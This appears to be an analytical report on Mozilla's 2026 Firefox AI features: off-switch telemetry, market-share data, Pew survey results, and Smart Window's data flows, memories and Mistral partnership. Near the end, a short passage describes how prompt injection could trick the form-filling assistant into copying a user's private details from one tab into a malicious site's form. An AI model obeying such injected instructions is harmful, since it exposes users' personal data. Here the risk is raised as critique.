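Varma took the sidebar figure from Mozilla's telemetry. It includes everyone who has ever tried a chatbot there, so the share who use one regularly must be smaller. The number of people who had tried Firefox's most prominent AI feature was not much larger than the number who had turned some AI off. Even if nobody did both, at least nine users in ten did neither. The Next Web wrote that these people "left everything on", but for the chatbot this only means that they left an unused entry in a menu. They may have been content with AI in Firefox, indifferent to it or unaware of it.

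Varma called the VPN "probably the most successful feature we’ve launched in a couple of years". By June, 2 million people had turned AI off completely, more than twice the 800,000 who were actively using the VPN. The comparison favors the AI switch, because blocking AI takes a minute and needs no sign-up, while people have to keep using the VPN to count as active users. Still, "almost nobody" is an odd description of 2 million people when Mozilla considers 800,000 a success. Dash's guess that only "a tiny percentage" of users wanted the button was about right, but Firefox is large enough that a tiny percentage is still a lot of people.

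A switch can also be valuable to people who never use it. Someone who is happy with Firefox's translation and tab grouping may still want a way out in case Mozilla adds something worse. This was Enzor-DeMeo's main conclusion. He wrote that users had taught him that "having a way out, an option, is the most important thing".

That may be true, but the 1% figure isn't evidence for it. People who value the switch without using it look the same in the data as people who have never heard of it. Mozilla could tell them apart by asking a random sample of users whether they know about the switch and whether it affects their choice of browser.

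### Whether users left

In December, many people threatened to leave Firefox. In June, TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026) claimed that the browser was losing millions of users a month. It relied on StatCounter's desktop figures, which measure each browser's share of page views on websites that carry StatCounter's tracking code. These figures don't count users, so Firefox's share can fall without anyone leaving if users of other browsers view more pages.

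The timing also makes the AI announcement a poor explanation for the fall. The table combines figures from TechSpot, TechnologyChecker, ITdaily's *Google Chrome Dominates Global Browser Market with 72 Percent* and Cubbins's *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (2026). The two November figures come from Cubbins and are probably also StatCounter's.

| Month | Firefox's share of desktop browsing |
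|---|---|
| May 2025 | 5.88% |
| September 2025 | 4.45% |
| November 2025 | 4.26% |
| May 2026 | 3.79% |
| September 2026 | 6.11% |
| November 2026 | 5.64% |

Firefox's share on StatCounter fell by 2.09 percentage points between May 2025 and May 2026, but 1.62 points of that drop came by November 2025, before Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive. The share then rose by more than 60% between May and September 2026. No other measure shows a gain on that scale, so StatCounter's figures are probably too erratic to show how users responded to one announcement.

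Mozilla employees have argued that StatCounter may miss Firefox users who block its tracking code. PiunikaWeb (2026) answered that people use ad blockers in other browsers too. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains the swings in StatCounter's figures. If StatCounter missed the same proportion of Firefox users every month, its figures would be too low, but the undercount wouldn't make them rise or fall.

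Cloudflare's figures are much steadier. They cover browser requests that Cloudflare classes as human, across its whole network and all devices. Firefox had 3.70% of this traffic in January 2026 and 3.64% in September, and the only large movement was a brief, unexplained rise in May. The third-quarter average fell from 3.85% in 2025 to 3.65% in 2026. Most of that drop had happened by January, so it could include people who left in December. But Firefox was also at 3.69% in the early summer of 2025, so the January figure was not unusual.

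Cloudflare and StatCounter disagree on whether Firefox's desktop share rose or fell. Cloudflare measured a fall from 8.04% to 7.40% between those two quarters, while StatCounter measured a rise from 4.45% to 6.11% between the two Septembers.

Neither could detect a small loss of users anyway. If 2 million people with average browsing habits had left, Firefox would have lost 1% of its traffic, and its share on Cloudflare would have dropped by about 0.04 percentage points, roughly the size of an ordinary monthly change. If 20 million had left, the drop would have been about 0.37 points and hard to miss.

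Mozilla's own count fits the question better because it tries to measure users rather than page views. Mozilla (2026) described the monthly total for phones and computers as mostly flat at around 200 million from 2021 to January 2026. PiunikaWeb also found the published figures largely stable in June. If Firefox had lost even 2 million users a month after the announcement, it would have lost about 14 million by July, when Mansfeld and Inden still put the total at roughly 200 million.

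A stable total doesn't rule out departures, because new users may replace the people who leave. In May 2026 Mozilla reported more than six million new installations through the screens on which phone users in the European Union choose a browser. Growth at Waterfox or LibreWolf would be more direct evidence that objectors had left, but a million new users would transform either project while equaling only 0.5% of Firefox's total. The available figures show no mass departure after December 2025, but they can't show whether a few million people left, or why.

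### What Pew's survey adds

To support his warning, Enzor-DeMeo cited Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults. Pew finished collecting answers on 23 February, the day before Mozilla released the AI controls. The survey found that 49% of adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. But 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as two years earlier.

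Other answers were similarly negative. Of the respondents, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure. Most (71%) also expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure.

The 49% of American adults who use chatbots and the 71% who fear for their data add up to 120%, so at least 20% must belong to both groups. These people might leave every AI feature in Firefox available and still distrust the companies behind the AI. People's settings are therefore a poor guide to their opinions, which supports Enzor-DeMeo's warning.

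Lack of interest may explain why so many people neither try AI nor block it. Of the 51% in the survey who don't use chatbots, 60% cited a lack of interest, according to The Next Web (2026), which is about 31% of all adults. A Firefox user who finds AI uninteresting has little reason to open the sidebar or look for the switch.

The Pew results apply only loosely to Firefox, because Pew asked Americans about AI in general, not about buttons in a browser, and Firefox is much more popular in some other countries. Fast Company Middle East put Firefox's share of desktop browsing at 19.4% in Germany and 5.4% in the United States.

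Even so, Pew's sample is a better guide to general opinion than the forums, because Pew designed it to represent all American adults, whereas forum users choose to post. Mozilla's forum thread on AI Window drew 978 replies, about five for every million Firefox users, and they were overwhelmingly hostile. In Pew's survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, and 31% thought it would be equally good and bad. So dislike of AI was far more common among the American public than the 1% would suggest, but much less uniform than in the thread.

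## Smart Window and the Mistral partnership

Mozilla had promised that its "Block AI enhancements" setting would also cover future AI features, and Smart Window was the first big test of that promise. Smart Window is a Firefox window with a built-in assistant that can read web pages and the user's open tabs and browsing history. It reached users two versions after the AI controls, and it is the closest thing Mozilla has built to the "AI Mode" that Enzor-DeMeo described to The Verge in December 2025.

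### From AI Window to Smart Window

Smart Window is the new name for AI Window, the assistant that drew a hostile reaction on Mozilla's forum in November 2025. Thurrott's *Mozilla Evolves Smart Window in Firefox Ahead of General Release* confirms the change, and Mozilla still uses names beginning with "ai-window" in Firefox's code. According to Windows Report's *Early first look*, Mozilla was already using the new name when a test version appeared in Nightly, soon after it announced the AI controls. In *Smart Window*, an August 2026 blog post, Mozilla presented AI Window as an early concept that it had broadened after watching how testers used it. It gave no reason for dropping "AI" from the name.

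| When | Firefox version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | None yet | Mozilla announced AI Window and opened a waitlist |
| Early 2026 | Nightly | A test version appeared under the name Smart Window |
| By May 2026 | 150 | The beta began to reach users in the United States and Canada |
| May 2026 | 151.0.2 | Users could make Smart Window their default window |
| August 2026 | Not specified | Mozilla added web search, suggested tab groups and picture previews of past pages |
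| September 2026 | 155 | The beta opened in France |
| October 2026 | 159 | The assistant began to monitor web pages, and form filling arrived at about the same time |

On 24 September, Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) reported that people outside those three countries could still only join a waitlist.

Smart Window works only on computers and requires a Mozilla account. Rudra (2026) set it up in May for an It's FOSS review, *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little*. Rudra signed in, visited a web page that activates the feature, and accepted new terms of use and a separate privacy policy. Rudra then had to choose one of three AI models and, finally, what the assistant could learn from. Mozilla had already ticked the boxes for chats and for browsing activity across Firefox.

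After that, the user can open a Smart Window from the main menu or convert an ordinary window, which Mozilla now calls a Classic Window. The tabs stay open, and the user can switch back from a menu in the title bar.

### What the model receives

Suppose someone looked at Denver hotels in a Classic Window last week and now asks the assistant to list them. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, as it stood in November 2026, this happens next:

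1. A small model on the user's device decides whether the request is a web search or a question for the assistant.
2. The assistant checks the titles and addresses of pages in the user's history, opens likely matches in the background and takes relevant text from them. It also looks for relevant "memories", which are short notes about the user's interests.
3. Firefox sends the question, the page text and the memories to a Mozilla server as one prompt.
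4. Mozilla forwards the prompt to an outside company's LLM. That company sees Mozilla's internet address instead of the user's.
5. If the model lacks the information it needs, Mozilla queries a search partner, Exa, without attaching personal identifiers.
6. The answer appears with a list of the memories used, and the user can ask again without them.

When someone asks a question in the sidebar, the assistant automatically includes the page on the screen with the question, according to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*. Users can add other recent tabs by typing "@". The assistant has no access to Private Windows, passwords, payment information or files on the device. The older chatbot sidebar, by contrast, can't access open tabs or browsing history.

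Mozilla's forwarding hides the user's IP address but not the prompt's contents. If someone asks about an order confirmation on the screen, the prompt may include their name and home address from the page.

Mozilla's 2 September post, *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, promises that Smart Window uses "only the context you share with it". But asking a question can count as sharing, because the assistant includes the current page and picks pages from the history by itself. In March, Varma told Thurrott that Smart Window was a "one-way door to AI", comparing it to a Private Window. Thurrott took this to mean that people could use AI without giving it their browsing context. But the released version has this context, which is its main advantage over a separate chatbot.

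Most of Firefox's earlier AI features ran on the user's device, but Smart Window's built-in models run on servers, probably partly because of their size. Mistral Small 4, which was added as an option in September, has 119 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 60 gigabytes of memory, far more than most laptops have.

Users can avoid Mozilla's servers by connecting their own model. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* explains how to connect remote services and models that run on the device, but it is meant for people who already know such tools and warns that Smart Window may not work as expected.

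For the built-in models, Mozilla makes these commitments:

| Data | Who processes it | What Mozilla promises |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | Mozilla, then the model's provider | Neither stores them, unless the user agrees to share chat logs with Mozilla. Firefox saves a copy on the device |
| History used to make memories | Mozilla | Mozilla deletes it after processing, and Firefox stores the memories on the device |
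| Web searches by the assistant | Exa | The query carries no personal identifiers |
| Technical and usage data | Mozilla | Mozilla uses it to run and improve the service, and may collect more during experiments |

Mozilla also promises that nobody trains the models on this data. Users can't inspect the servers, so they have to trust these promises. A network traffic test like Quabeck's can show that Firefox sends data to Mozilla, but not whether Mozilla or the model's provider deletes it.

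### What the assistant remembers

A memory might read "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine". To create the first memories, Firefox may use up to 60 days of browsing history or 3,000 items, whichever limit it reaches first, according to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*, a support page from May. Firefox sends this material to a Mozilla server, which returns the memories. Firefox updates them after the user visits 30 new pages, sends 10 messages or starts browsing noticeably different topics. Mozilla filters out sensitive subjects such as health and finance, and memories expire unless later activity suggests they still apply.

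The same page describes the data as "not accessible to Mozilla" and then explains that Mozilla's servers briefly process it. The first statement can only be true of the finished memories, because Mozilla's servers hold the browsing history used to create them.

This is the weakest part of Smart Window's claim to be opt-in. Someone who tries it for five minutes and leaves the boxes ticked may send Mozilla two months of browsing from before they agreed to anything. Clearing the browsing history later doesn't delete the memories, and the assistant can still use them after the user turns off learning. The user has to delete them separately. Mozilla could fix most of this by leaving the boxes unticked by default and using only pages visited after setup.

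### Mistral and the choice of models

In May, Smart Window offered three models, according to Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window*. The one labelled "Fast" was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, "Flexible" was a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and "Personalized" was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Mozilla tests models on tasks such as summarising pages and comparing products, checks how they handle harmful content, and considers what they cost to run. It also limits how much each person can chat per day.

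The labels help people who know little about AI, but they can hide who made a model. Rudra chose the personalised option without noticing that it came from OpenAI, and had to go into the settings to change it.

On 16 September 2026, Mozilla and the French AI company Mistral announced that Mistral Small 4 would become one of the models users could choose. France became the first new market for the beta, with support for French. Mozilla said it had picked the model partly for its performance in several languages, and planned to expand to more of Europe later in the year. Mistral named the United Kingdom and Germany as the next countries.

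The companies had worked together before. Mozilla already offered Mistral's chatbot in the sidebar. It had also used a Mistral model for Shake to Summarize since September 2025, as Mozilla's *Under the hood* explains.

Mozilla justified the partnership as a defence against concentrated power. It warned that a few companies with closed models could control the browser, the search engine, the AI model and the services that connect them. People would then use whichever AI came with their browser, and might never try a better model from a smaller company. A browser that offers several companies' models gives those companies a way to compete and lets users switch models. Mistral, for example, can reach Firefox users without making its own browser.

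The argument is strongest against Google, which owns Chrome, the leading search engine and Gemini. But Google also supplies one of Smart Window's three models and much of Mozilla's income. *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Mistral's model replaced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as the "Personalized" option, so the partnership didn't give users more models to choose from. OpenAI had published its model for anyone to download, so the swap replaced one open model with another and brought in a European supplier.

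Mozilla also decides which models appear and can remove them at any time. The custom option gives users more independence from any one supplier, though few people will set it up. Neither company disclosed financial terms in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the partnership was one of the "AI placement deals" that Pierce mentioned in December.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, answered Mozilla's warning with "Fair enough" and tried the assistant. In *Mozilla and Mistral*, Downes (2026) reported that he first asked it who wrote the page he was looking at, and it got the answer wrong. One wrong answer is weak evidence of overall quality, and Rudra had found the summaries good in May.

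Many of the people who objected in December had not asked for a choice of AI suppliers. Replacing an American company with a French one does nothing for someone who objects to LLMs altogether. Mozilla starts from Dash's premise that many people will use AI anyway, and argues about who should control it. Even if Mozilla is right about that, it hasn't answered people who wanted no assistant in Firefox at all, for whom the off switch matters more than the choice of models.

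### Kontos's warning about the privacy terms

In September, Kontos posted a "warning flag" on Bluesky about the privacy policy of the collaboration with Mistral, and ended his posts by writing that "even useful tools need boundaries". In his essay of 18 September, he described a general fear that an LLM in the browser means sending browsing data out or letting third parties process it. He didn't name the clause that worried him or mention a reply from either company.

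At least two parts of Mozilla's notice give that fear some basis. One allows Mozilla to make memories from activity in Classic Windows, and to process that activity on a Mozilla server by default. Another lists the legal grounds for doing so, which include both the user's consent and Mozilla's own "legitimate interest" in offering a more personal service. European data protection law accepts legitimate interest as a ground for using personal data without consent, unless the person's own interests outweigh it. This became more important when the beta opened in France.

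Mistral had already said in the partnership announcement that partners agree to "zero data retention" and that Mozilla's servers don't save conversations by default. These promises limit how long the companies hold the data, but Kontos objected to sending it to them at all.

### Whether the off switch covers Smart Window

Mozilla kept its promise about future features with Smart Window. According to Mozilla's support page, the feature is blocked for anyone who had already turned on Block AI enhancements. Rudra, who prefers to keep AI out of Firefox "on most days", wrote that the toggle "does exactly what it says". Mozilla repeated the promise in its 2 September post.

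The protection applies only when the toggle is on. A user who instead blocked the five original features one by one would have to block Smart Window separately.

Whether Smart Window is opt-in again depends on what the term means. It passes Archibald's test, because the assistant doesn't run until the user signs in, accepts the terms and completes the setup. It fails the stricter test that nothing should appear until the user asks. Where the beta is available, Firefox shows a menu entry and a "Get started" link in the settings, and Mozilla tells people who don't want to see these "access points" to block the feature. It is unclear from Mozilla's September post whether Smart Window also has its own pop-up. Smart Window fails the strictest test too, because it is part of Firefox rather than an extension.

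Rudra concluded that Mozilla had "mostly lived up to the opt-in commitments" it made in November 2025. "Mostly" seems right, because users have to opt in to Smart Window, but once they entered it, they had to opt out if they didn't want it to learn from their browsing.

### Mozilla's position in autumn 2026

By the autumn, Mozilla was presenting AI as a matter of personal preference. Varma had told TechRadar's Moore (2026) in August, in *Striking the right balance starts with recognising that every user has different*, that balance begins with accepting that people expect different things from a browser. In September, Mozilla wrote that it didn't think there was "one right answer" about how much AI to use. Its public roadmap, *See what's next for Firefox*, updated on 7 October, listed three Smart Window features under the slogan "AI, but with control and choice". One helps users resume earlier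 browsing, another watches web pages for changes, and the third fills in forms.

Mozilla announced in August that the assistant would be able to fill out forms. In September its support page still said that the assistant couldn't fill out forms, click buttons or "act independently in any way". On 27 October, Agarwal (2026), in *Firefox can now fill out boring forms and monitor websites for you*, reported that the assistant could complete forms with information from the user's open tabs. The page monitoring in Firefox 159 can alert users to price cuts and restocked products, according to Schäfer, in *Mozilla Firefox 159*.

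Prompt injection is more dangerous when the assistant can fill in forms. An attacker could trick it into copying private details from one tab into a form on a malicious site, and the user might submit the form without checking it.

The forum user had predicted this kind of gradual expansion in the restaurant story, where the nugget ended up in everyone's curry. But Mozilla has kept the new abilities inside Smart Window, and Firefox still opens a Classic Window unless the user chooses otherwise.
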